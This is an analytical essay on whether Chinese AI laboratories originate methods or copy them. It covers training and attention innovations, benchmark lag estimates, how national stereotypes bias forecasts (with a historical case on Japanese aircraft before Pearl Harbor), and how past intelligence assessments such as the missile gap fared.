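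Independent tests support Muon, though they don't confirm a twofold saving in general. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the American start-up Essential AI, found that Muon's advantage was greatest with large batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on both Nvidia's Nemotron Nano V3 design and a larger model.

DeepSeek has since used Muon at a much larger scale. Training V4 Pro took about 10^25 operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which is almost 200 times as many as the Nvidia test. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) credits both Jordan and Moonshot for Muon's growing use. Muon is not well described as either an American or a Chinese invention.

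Kimi K3's two architectural changes are more clearly Moonshot's own. The first, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the model updates the memory M:

M′ = M D + β (v − M D k) kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value. D makes the memory's old contents fade. The part in brackets is the difference between the true value and what the memory would have predicted, and β controls how strongly the model corrects that difference.

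*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method in which the whole memory fades at one rate. Kimi Delta Attention gives each feature its own rate. If the whole memory kept 90% of its contents at each token, almost nothing would remain after 100 tokens, whereas a single feature that kept 99.9% would still have about 90% of its contents.

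Kimi Delta Attention has a memory of fixed size, which can't hold every detail of a long text. K3 therefore uses it in 69 layers and full attention in the other 24.

The second change, Attention Residuals, alters how layers pass on information. In an ordinary model, each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Attention Residuals replaces this sum with a weighted average, and each layer learns which earlier layers to favour (*Depth Memory*, 2026). DeepSeek changed the same part of the network differently in V4. It gave the model several parallel streams of information and restricted how they mix, so that signals can't grow out of control across many layers.

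Moonshot has said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. But that figure also includes better data and other design changes, so nobody can tell from it how much the two inventions contributed.

Researchers outside China began building on the work within months. *Complex KDA* (2026), funded by German, Swiss and European Union sources, studies and extends Kimi Delta Attention. This early academic interest is weaker evidence than GRPO's place in standard software.

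### Adoption, peer review and prizes

Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. At the time, SpaceX was planning to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Anysphere could afford to license an American model, so its choice of K2.5 is good evidence that the model was useful. The choice is weaker evidence that K2.5 was original, because a cheap, well-made copy would also have been worth building on.

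Peer reviewers check whether a method is new and whether the evidence supports it, not whether the resulting model is the best in the world. *Nature*'s reviewers examined how DeepSeek trained R1, and Zhao and colleagues presented their paper at a leading conference on computer architecture in 2025.

In 2025 a DeepSeek paper on sparse attention won a best paper award at ACL, the main conference on language processing, and Alibaba's paper on gated attention won one at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But prizes, like citations, leave out work that laboratories keep secret. OpenAI or Anthropic may have found an equivalent of latent attention years ago without publishing it. Prizes and citations can therefore show that Chinese laboratories do original work, but not that they do more of it than their American rivals.

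### Counting papers, models and people

Stanford's AI Index tries to measure research across whole countries. An AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the main counts from the 2026 edition:

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2025 | United States 50, China 30 | How good each model is |
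| Share of the 100 most cited papers | China 41% in 2024, up from 33% in 2021 | Research that companies never publish |
| Total publications and patents granted | China leads | Whether anyone uses the results |
| High-impact patents | United States leads | Methods that laboratories publish freely instead of patenting |

China's share of the most cited papers rose from 33% to 41%, a difference of only eight papers. The list also covers all of AI, including fields that have little to do with large language models. The count of notable models gives GPT-5 the same weight as a model far below the frontier.

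Some of the researchers behind these methods trained in the United States and others in China. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's co-founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. GRPO came largely from students at Chinese universities. Three of the main contributors to *DeepSeekMath* did the work as DeepSeek interns, one from Tsinghua University and two from Peking University. Two companies are a small sample, but GRPO shows that researchers can develop a widely adopted method without American training.

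According to the digest, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with a drop of 80% in 2025 alone. If Chinese graduates account for much of the fall, Chinese laboratories will have more people to hire. However, the figures cover all nationalities and don't show where researchers went instead.

### The American record at the frontier

The strongest evidence against Chinese originality concerns the most advanced work. No Chinese model topped Epoch AI's index between 2023 and mid-August 2026, and the first reasoning model was American. None of the Chinese methods described above introduced a new kind of capability, though GRPO helped others develop an existing one.

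A common reply is that Chinese laboratories lack computing power rather than ideas. Epoch's figures partly support this. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored 141.8, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier, with roughly an eighth of the training compute. But R1 had the advantage of coming later, since laboratories generally need less compute for the same score as methods improve.

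A comparison of models from the same summer avoids this problem. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released 11 days later, scored 139.6 with almost the same training compute. This result makes it unlikely that Chinese laboratories trail mainly because they use their chips badly. It doesn't show that Alibaba was more inventive, because Alibaba may have learned from the outputs of American models and OpenAI keeps its best work for its closed models.

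More computing power also allows more experiments. A laboratory that wants to open a new line of research has to try many ideas that fail, some of them at considerable scale. DeepSeek published GRPO, a method it could use to train reasoning models, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It apparently lacked the computing power to use GRPO on a large model, or the conviction that this would work. After o1 showed that it was worth doing, DeepSeek needed only four months to do it. This sequence is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but equally consistent with a laboratory that waits for others to take the risk.

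In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". They blamed inefficient attention, too little computing power for post-training, and weak performance on agent tasks. For V3.2, they raised spending on post-training to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, up from about 0.2% for V3 a year earlier.

Epoch's scores support this account of the problem, although authors have a reason to describe a problem as serious when they are about to present a solution. The best American model was almost five points ahead of the best Chinese one in August 2025, after GPT-5's release, and almost nine ahead in December. The gap narrowed again in 2026. DeepSeek described V3.2 itself as comparable to GPT-5, but Epoch scored it more than five points lower, level with OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from April 2025.

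### Whether originality helps to predict the next two years

Chinese laboratories already invent methods that others adopt, and will very probably continue to do so. It is much less certain whether one of them will be the first to develop a new kind of capability. "Imitator or innovator" is a poor question for a forecast because the answer depends on whether it refers to methods or to new kinds of capability.

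SemiAnalysis divides AI history into three eras, and American companies began all three. This record gives a crude way to estimate the chance that the next era begins in China. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating chances from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. If two new eras begin within two years, the chance that China starts at least one of them is about a third. Three cases are too few to give a precise estimate or to rule out a Chinese breakthrough.

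Inventing efficient methods may not close the gap either. If DeepSeek halves the cost of training and publishes how, OpenAI can do the same, unless it already had an equivalent method. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power, so a published method could help them more in absolute terms. A Chinese laboratory gains on its rivals only if it keeps the method secret, as some may start to do, or if American companies are slow to adopt it.

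To forecast the lag, it would be more useful to know how much computing power Chinese laboratories can spare for risky experiments and how long American laboratories can keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, but this secrecy delayed DeepSeek by only about four months.

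## How national stereotypes enter the estimates

An analyst trying to forecast whether a Chinese laboratory will open a new line of AI research has only three eras of history to draw on. With so little evidence, general beliefs about China can determine the forecast. Two common beliefs lead to opposite errors. People who think China can only copy tend to underestimate it, and its successes then surprise them. People who think of China as one tireless organisation run by the state tend to overestimate it.

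### "China can only copy"

*Why China can't innovate* (Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan, *Harvard Business Review*, March 2014) reported a common belief that China is "largely a land of rule-bound rote learners" where breakthroughs are rare. The article was less blunt than its title, which became a popular headline. It opened with a list of Chinese inventions, including gunpowder, the compass and paper money, and its subtitle was "and what it's doing about it".

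Other writers of the time blamed China's political system rather than its people. Wadhwa's *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can’t* (2013) made that distinction in its title. The Diplomat's *Why China Can’t Innovate* (2014) argued that China's leaders praised innovation in the abstract while running a system that did not encourage it. Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article criticising the governance of state universities for leaving "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people".

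The argument about universities is specific enough to check. GRPO, DeepSeek's widely adopted training method, came largely from students at two state universities. State control hasn't prevented these students from inventing something important, although one method doesn't refute the argument.

Recent statements about AI tend to be narrower. Alexandr Wang's January 2025 remark about DeepSeek's undisclosed chips and the American agencies' September 2026 accusations of distillation are factual claims with some evidence behind them. They become stereotypes when people use them to explain every Chinese success before examining it. In July 2026, NDTV reported that some observers took Kimi K3 as a sign that Chinese companies were no longer simply copying, which suggests that many had assumed they were.

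The same month, Laurie Chen of Reuters wrote that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had stunned industry observers and undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall ability, so the consensus was about right. Some of the observers may have privately expected a much longer lag.

### "A state that directs everything and never tires"

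The opposite belief can appear in the same article. Wadhwa also wrote that China's government "will do whatever it takes to leap ahead", including stealing Western technology. On this view, the state is determined and well funded, and only its people's lack of freedom holds it back. Without that last assumption, the forecast becomes alarming.

Intelligence officers have made this kind of error about other rivals. In *Pearl Harbor*, a 1960s essay for the CIA, Northridge warned colleagues against national stereotypes. Yet the essay describes "the Communists" as waging one campaign with every political weapon available, although the Soviet Union and China were by then openly at odds. American officials had also recently feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

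The belief that China acts as a unified state encourages analysts to add up the country's resources as if one laboratory could use them all. The figures for China's electricity supply and its stock of AI chips are national totals of this kind. But Chinese developers compete with one another and make different choices, such as whether to rely on data centres abroad or on Huawei's chips. The American agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ran them.

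Another version of the error is to assume that the follower never slows down. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV in July 2026 that the gap between open and closed models was "collapsing exponentially". He said catching up used to take ten months and now took four, and that soon there would be no gap. He was talking about open models rather than the Chinese state, but forecasts about China often rely on the same assumption.

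UK AISI's figures, which NDTV was reporting, show a slower change. Padmanabhuni's numbers match the top of the institute's range for 2025 and the bottom of its range for 2026, giving a fall of six months. The midpoints fell by only 2.5 months, from 8 to 5.5. Chinese laboratories also stall sometimes, as Z.ai did when it missed the planned date for its next flagship model, which had not appeared by November.

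### Japanese aircraft before Pearl Harbor

American assessments of Japanese air power before December 1941 show how a belief about copying can persist after the facts that justified it have changed. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a history thesis, draws on the reports of American attachés, the officers posted to the embassy in Tokyo. According to the thesis, the Japanese navy had 32 aircraft in 1919, all of foreign origin. Through the 1920s Japan bought the best foreign designs and copied them. The attachés could tour the factories and question the designers, and they described this practice accurately.

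By 1937 Japanese companies were designing their own aircraft. Japan went to war with China that year, and its authorities became far more secretive. With little new information, most American reports still described Japanese companies as the copyists they had been in the 1920s.

Some good evidence still got through:

| Aircraft | What the Americans had to go on | What they concluded | What was true |
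|---|---|---|---|
| A5M fighter | Chinese tests of one shot down in February 1938 | Japan no longer needed foreign supplies to build aircraft | Correct |
| G3M bomber | An hour's inspection in July 1939 | A copy of a German Heinkel, with wing parts from Junkers | A Japanese design |
| B5N attack aircraft | Photographs, an inspection, and Chinese tests of a captured one | Mostly accurate performance figures, with no mention of who designed it | A Japanese design, and the best of its kind in the world until mid-1942 |
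| Zero fighter | A visit to the cockpit in January 1941 | Some readers doubted the weight and speed in the report | Better than any American fighter of the time |

The Zero report came from an assistant naval attaché whom the Japanese let sit in the aircraft at an exhibition. He noted its weight, its engine power and the alloy in its wings. Drawing on the historian Thomas Mahnken, Pyke writes that some readers accused him of understating the fighter's weight and overstating its speed. Two months earlier, a supposedly reliable source had said the Zero had two engines, one pulling and one pushing. No such aircraft existed, but the naval attaché named a foreign design as its basis.

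Published opinion was cruder. In 1939 the military writer Fletcher Pratt claimed that the Japanese made poor pilots because they were short-sighted and had defective inner ears. William Puleston, who had directed American naval intelligence until 1937, wrote in 1941 that American aircraft were faster and better designed than Japanese ones, partly because the Japanese lacked inventiveness. Northridge recalls a popular story in which Japan stole British warship plans containing planted errors, and the ships it built from them capsized at launch.

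The war soon showed how wrong these views were. Dower notes in *The Failure of Imagination* (2010) that the Americans had underestimated the Zero's range, speed and manoeuvrability. Japan was building more than twice as many military aircraft a month as the Americans thought, and the average pilot in its carrier groups had over 800 hours of flying experience. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, later used a racial insult for the Japanese when he told a lawyer for the congressional inquiry that he had never thought they could carry out such an attack so far from home.

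American intelligence did much better on Japan's industrial weaknesses. Analysts reported shortages of machine tools, skilled workers and raw materials, and correctly concluded that Japan could not win a long war of attrition. Oxen had to haul even new fighters from the factory in Nagoya to an airfield. Pyke calls the industrial assessments highly accurate, which is hard to reconcile with Dower's figure for monthly production. The analysts seem to have identified the right weaknesses but misjudged output.

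Historians disagree about how much racism explains these misjudgments of Japan. Pyke reads Dower's 1986 book, *War without Mercy*, as making racism central, while Dower's 2010 text calls it "part of the answer, but only part". Pyke mainly blames Japanese secrecy, which left observers relying on what they already believed. Secrecy explains why good reports were scarce, but not why people misread the ones they had. The Chinese captured and tested a B5N, but none of the American reports on that aircraft recognised it as a Japanese design.

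Underestimates can also turn into overestimates quickly. In an introduction to Dower, the historian Laura Hein writes that the shock of Pearl Harbor sent Americans straight from underestimating Japan to "wild anxiety". DeepSeek's R1 had a similar effect on a much smaller scale in January 2025, when many commentators decided that China had caught up.

Analysts of Chinese AI can download and test most leading Chinese models, so they have much better access than the attachés had in 1941. Their position is closer to that of the attachés in the 1920s. Analysts would lose some of this access if more Chinese laboratories kept their best models closed, as Alibaba has.

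### Two analysts and one benchmark score

A stereotype can act as a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability they should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a Chinese developer reports a score on a public test that matches the score of an American model released three months earlier. Before seeing the score, Alice gives a 10% chance that the Chinese model is as capable as the American one, because she thinks Chinese laboratories mostly copy. Ben gives it 60%. They agree that a model this capable would get such a score 80% of the time, and that a weaker model would get it 20% of the time, because test questions were in its training data or it was trained specifically for the test.

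- The evidence multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- Alice's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31%.
- Ben's odds rise from 1.5 to 6, which is 86%.

Alice and Ben have both reasoned correctly from the same score, but their estimates are still 55 points apart. If the model also does well on a held-out test, which a truly capable model would do 80% of the time and a weaker one only 5% of the time, the odds that it is truly capable rise 16-fold. Alice's estimate rises to 88% and Ben's to 99%, so good evidence can overcome a low prior like Alice's.

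Carol also starts at 10%, but she assumes that a Chinese laboratory with a weak model would almost certainly have trained on the public test, so she gives such a model a 70% chance of getting the reported score. The score then multiplies her odds by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, which raises her probability from 10% to 11%. Even ten such independent results would raise it only to 30%.

Carol's 70% is reasonable if she got it by checking how often past scores held up. If it comes from the same general belief that gave her the 10%, public scores can hardly ever correct that belief. Low scores can be discounted in the same way, because someone convinced that the Chinese state hides its best models can dismiss any poor result as deception.

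### Double standards and mirror-imaging

Carol's reasoning easily becomes a double standard that attributes every success to theft and every failure to national character. American observers disagreed about which German aircraft the G3M was copied from, but they never doubted that it was a copy. In 1939 an attaché watched Japanese fighters take off at night in what he called a perfect but very open formation. Pyke takes the remark to imply that the pilots couldn't fly closer together. But the Japanese had widened their formations on purpose, as other major air forces did, to give each pilot room to manoeuvre.

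An analyst applies a double standard if they attribute GLM-5.3's improvement at hacking to distillation and GLM-5.5's delay to a lack of talent, but assume that an American laboratory delayed its model to make it safer. Any of these explanations might be true, but each needs its own evidence.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival does things the way one's own side does. For example, American engineers could not understand why Japan would build a fighter as light as the Zero. Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the designer saved weight by leaving out pilot armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. This gave the Zero exceptional range and agility but made it very vulnerable when hit.

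American AI laboratories reached the frontier with enormous amounts of computing power. An analyst who assumes this is the only way will judge Chinese models by counting chips, and will miss what a laboratory gains from methods such as latent attention. This mirror-imaging can also produce overestimates. American laboratories often wait months to release a finished model, and an analyst who assumed that Chinese laboratories did the same would credit them with better unreleased models than they probably have.

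### Measured neglect of Chinese science

A stereotype can also affect which sources people believe. In September 1940, Chinese pilots who had fought the Japanese gave Japan's carrier air groups particularly high praise. Pyke notes that American readers could easily dismiss such views because China's own air force was of mixed quality.

Economists have measured something similar in science. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, asked whether American chemists cite Chinese research as often as comparable research from other countries. They chose chemistry because China has long been strong in it, so a citation gap would be harder to explain by poor research.

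Economists identified the most prolific 1% of lead researchers in 31 leading journals. Excluding those in the United States left 751 chemists, 156 of them in China. Together, the 751 chemists published 78,541 articles between 2000 and 2018. The economists then counted citations to these articles, up to 2021, from articles whose authors all worked at American institutions. To allow for quality, they compared matched pairs of articles.

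Chinese articles received 28% fewer American citations than comparable articles from elsewhere. The raw gap across all of chemistry was wider, at 0.94 American citations per Chinese article against 1.92 per article from other foreign countries. No other leading chemistry nation had such a shortfall, and China's stayed about the same for two decades while its share of the world's scientific publications rose from 5% to 26%.

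The most likely explanation for the citation discount is that scientists cite people they know or have heard of. Hostility towards Chinese people doesn't seem to be the cause. Qiu and colleagues found no similar discount for researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China, and the discount was only half as large for researchers in China who had trained in the United States. They also conclude that it doesn't reflect a perception that Chinese work is worse. In the January 2023 version of their paper, the discount was also absent when the American scientists citing the work had Chinese names, but the introduction to the July 2023 revision no longer mentions this.

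The study is therefore better evidence of inattention than of prejudice, but inattention can still lead an analyst to overlook a Chinese advance. The effect may be weaker in AI than in chemistry. GRPO spread through American software within about two years of its publication, and a new Chinese model is reported in the news the day it comes out.

Citation counts can also make China look stronger than it is. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) found that Chinese scientists favour research from their own country more than scientists in any other major country do. After adjusting for this home bias, it ranked China fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The Stanford AI Index's figure of 41% for China's share of the most cited AI papers could be too high for the same reason. But giving more weight to foreign citations could make China look too weak, if foreign scientists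 overlook Chinese work in other fields as they do in chemistry.

Neither study tests how people judge AI, so neither can show how far stereotypes distort estimates of China's lag. To test this, researchers could give many analysts the same table of benchmark results, tell a random half that the developer was Chinese and the other half that it was American, and ask each analyst how far the model was behind the frontier. Any difference between the two groups' average estimates that was too large to be chance would come from the developer's stated nationality.

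### Telling warranted doubt from prejudice

Doubts about Chinese claims often rest on evidence. CAISI measured a lower score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a software test than DeepSeek had reported, and Anthropic has published detailed accusations of distillation against Chinese laboratories. An analyst who ignored such evidence for fear of seeming prejudiced would overestimate those laboratories. But other Chinese claims have proved accurate, such as DeepSeek's reported score on a graduate-level science test, and these should count in the laboratories' favour.

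Suspicions about a Chinese model can be checked by holding American models to the same standard. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower on CAISI's run of the software test than in the published figures, but its shortfall was much smaller than V4 Pro's, so there is still some reason to doubt DeepSeek's figure. The suspicion that V4 Pro's uneven results are a sign of Chinese copying is weaker, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile.

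An analyst can also estimate how far behind a model is before learning who made it. If the estimate changes once they know, they should be able to name the fact that changed it. Evidence that the developer had previously trained on test questions would justify a change, but the developer's nationality would not.

It also helps to decide what would count as proof before test results come out. Someone who doubts that a Chinese model is only three months behind could name a held-out test and the score that would change their mind. If the model reaches that score and they find a new reason to doubt it, their doubt probably never depended on the evidence. People who expect China to overtake the United States should likewise say what result would make them give up that forecast.

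Beliefs about a country's abilities can go out of date, so assessments should record when they were last checked. The attachés who called Japan a nation of copyists were right in 1925 but wrong by 1937, and few of them seem to have asked when anyone had last checked. The same question applies to claims about Chinese AI that rest on the chatbots of 2023.

Analysts can record the direction of their errors as well as the size. If a forecaster is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate China's capability and the errors are independent, five misses in a row should fall on the same side only about 6% of the time. Forecasts about the same few laboratories tend to go wrong together, however, so it would take more than five to be sure. A longer run would be a strong sign of bias, though a faulty method could cause that bias as easily as a stereotype could.

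## Intelligence assessments and how past estimates fared

Outsiders can't easily check intelligence agencies' record on Chinese AI, because the agencies publish few judgements that later events could prove wrong. Neither of the last two annual threat assessments from the American agencies includes an estimate of how many months China is behind. Company heads, officials and journalists have been more specific. Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most of their claims underestimated China. Since then, they have both underestimated and overestimated it.

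### How agencies make an assessment

Agencies start by collecting information on Chinese AI from open and secret sources. The open ones include research papers, company accounts, government tenders and downloadable models, and are enough to measure how far behind a published model is. Secret sources, including intercepted messages, informants and satellite images, matter most for things outsiders can't see, such as a model the Chinese army keeps to itself.

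Analysts then judge capability and intent separately because they need different evidence for each. A hacking test can show that a model is able to break into a simulated network, but not whether anyone in Beijing wants to use it that way. Government plans are evidence of ambition, but analysts have to look elsewhere to judge whether China has the means to achieve it.

American intelligence analysts express probability in set phrases. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their work, defines "likely" and "probably" as a chance of 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. An analyst whose only source is an unreliable informant might judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

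Other agencies review the draft and can dissent. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), the group of American spy agencies, based its latest Annual Threat Assessment on information available up to 14 March. The National Intelligence Council coordinated the work and consulted every agency in the group and the wider government. The agencies' heads testified on the assessment to the Senate on 18 March.

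The public version omits most of the evidence, but the council offers policymakers more in a classified setting. When a sentence is vague, public readers can't tell whether the agencies know little or are withholding what they know.

### Chinese AI in the Annual Threat Assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) assessed that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This was a safe judgement because the Chinese government had published a similar goal in 2017. The office also thought the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks.

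The passage on AI describes a boom in generative AI and many new Chinese models. It doesn't name DeepSeek or compare any Chinese model with an American one, although DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier.

The 2026 assessment contains even less about China's capability. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and write that it aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They also write that it is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They don't give a probability for any of these statements.

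The same agencies are much more precise about missiles. They project that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will grow from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035.

| Judgement | Could later events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|
| China almost certainly has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030 (2025) | Hardly, since China had already published a similar goal |
| The Chinese army probably plans to use language models for deception (2025) | Only if its plans become known |
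| China will face challenges in producing advanced chips in volume without the most advanced chip-printing machines (2025) | Partly, but there is no production figure |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI (2026) | Yes, but few people dispute it |
| More than 16,000 missiles will threaten the United States by 2035 (2026) | Yes |

Missiles are easier to count than AI ability is to measure, so some of the difference is reasonable. But CAISI, another part of the US government, published a numerical estimate of the AI gap only two months later. The intelligence agencies could have published a rough range, or named a test and the date by which they expected a Chinese model to pass it.

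The 2030 goal is also easy to misread as a forecast. Qian argues that Americans who fear China is winning often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Talent is an example. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of that year. The agencies mentioned China's talent as a reason for its wide use of AI. That talent may well be enough for wide use, but it is weaker evidence that China will reach the frontier.

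The agencies' emphasis also changes from year to year without explanation. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three assessments and finds that AI has a much larger role in the newest one. But the agencies now say little of substance about AI disinformation, which officials discussed at length in 2024, so readers can't tell whether the 2025 judgement about the Chinese army's plans for deception held up. Defense One notes that the Trump administration has dismantled efforts against misinformation, so policy rather than new evidence may explain the change.

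A review in The National Interest (2026) gave the assessment a strong grade for its analysis of cyber threats but criticized the agencies for hedging on the most pressing dangers, including specific cyber operations already under way.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, six heads of cyber security agencies said they expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence. They warned that the timeline was months rather than years. Two of the signatories were American, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had one each.

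The statement does not mention China or any company or model. Most of it is advice to company boards on matters such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems. The six officials signed the same text, so their signatures aren't six independent assessments. They also didn't define the industry expectations they said AI would exceed, so the warning's accuracy is almost impossible to judge.

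CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to become broadly available to the public within the year. That forecast is easier to check because it is more definite, but it goes beyond what the agencies wrote. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download about two months later, only partly fits the forecast. It roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on one test but was well behind the best American models on others.

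Axios' *Behind the Curtain* linked the warning to China. Citing unnamed officials, it reported that China and Japan had moved closer to the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected. The article doesn't say what the agencies had expected, so the size of their error is unknown. It would be two or three months if they had expected the lag of six to ten months that UK AISI measured in hacking in 2025 and then saw its newer figure of four to seven, but much larger if they had expected a lag of two years.

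The evidence about Japan is weak. Fugu Ultra, a product from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including American ones. It may be useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that Japan can train a frontier model. The article also quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who thinks it quite possible that China has very good private models. His caution is reasonable because outsiders can't see private models, but he gave no evidence that these exist.

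Britain's most specific public figure for the lag is still UK AISI's, which comes from a testing institute rather than an intelligence agency.

### Two reports to Congress

Congress received two reports on the subject within three days in November 2026. The first, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, came out on November 18 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commission found that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still trailed Nvidia and that the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of export controls.

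The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the second report two days later, together with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their staff investigated for seven months, obtained documents from three American companies that use Chinese models, received classified briefings and added a classified annex. The committees concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially hacking.

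The two reports are compatible, because a country can be short of chips and still produce a model that is good at hacking. But the public evidence for the House committees' claim is mixed. The committees cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. NIST's estimate of a four-month lag also supports the claim, but Epoch's estimate of six to seven months does not.

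Testing by the company Irregular also suggests a longer lag. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The committees have better evidence that models behind the frontier can do harm. They describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

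In their foreword, the committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment and DJI's drones, and write that "in each case, the warning came early." Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but American carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen chose cases in which they think the warning was right, and a list of all past warnings would also include threats that never appeared.

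### Why analysts have reason to warn

An analyst who fails to warn of a real threat usually suffers more than one who raises a false alarm. Congress investigated Pearl Harbor, but there is rarely an inquiry into an attack that didn't happen. This affects how sure an analyst needs to be before giving a warning. If M is the cost to the analyst of a missed threat and F the cost of a false alarm, it pays to warn when the probability of the threat is higher than

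F / (F + M)

If missing a threat does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a warning is justified when the threat's probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who correctly followed this rule and warned of many unrelated threats, each with a 10% probability, would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Such a warning therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast that the threat will probably appear.

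Budget incentives can also lead to overestimates. An agency or armed service that reports a growing threat has a better case for more money, and taxpayers bear most of the cost if the threat turns out to be small.

However, false alarms can also harm the agencies. In 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The invasion and the inquiries that followed did lasting damage to the agencies' reputation and led to stricter standards, including Directive 203. Officials defending a policy may also prefer to play down a threat. In June 2025, for example, Jeffrey Kessler's low figure for Huawei's chip production made the export controls he ran look effective.

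Secrecy makes any bias harder to correct. Anyone can rerun CAISI's public tests on a Chinese model, but few people can read the House committees' classified annex. If an official hints that secret evidence supports a claim, outsiders have to trust the official or ignore the hint.

### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The best-documented American overestimate of a rival's technology was of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, the US Air Force projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by 1960. That was several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy.

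The Air Force based its figure of 500 missiles on how many Soviet factories could produce, not on missiles anyone had seen, and assumed that the Soviet leaders would build them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was a poor weapon because it was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a large, exposed launch pad. The Soviet Union deployed very few and waited for a better design.

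| Source | Date the figure refers to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force projection, 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 on launchers |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later historians' usual figure | 1961 | About 4 |

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, and the government has since declassified both of these. The first was at least 35 times too high. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest figures for Soviet forces, and Army and Navy intelligence the lowest. Each service's estimate suited its budget, because the Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, though this doesn't prove that anyone distorted the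 evidence.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956. The photographs showed no large missile force, but they covered too little of the country to rule one out. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot one down. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he couldn't publish his evidence without exposing the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful campaign for president that year.

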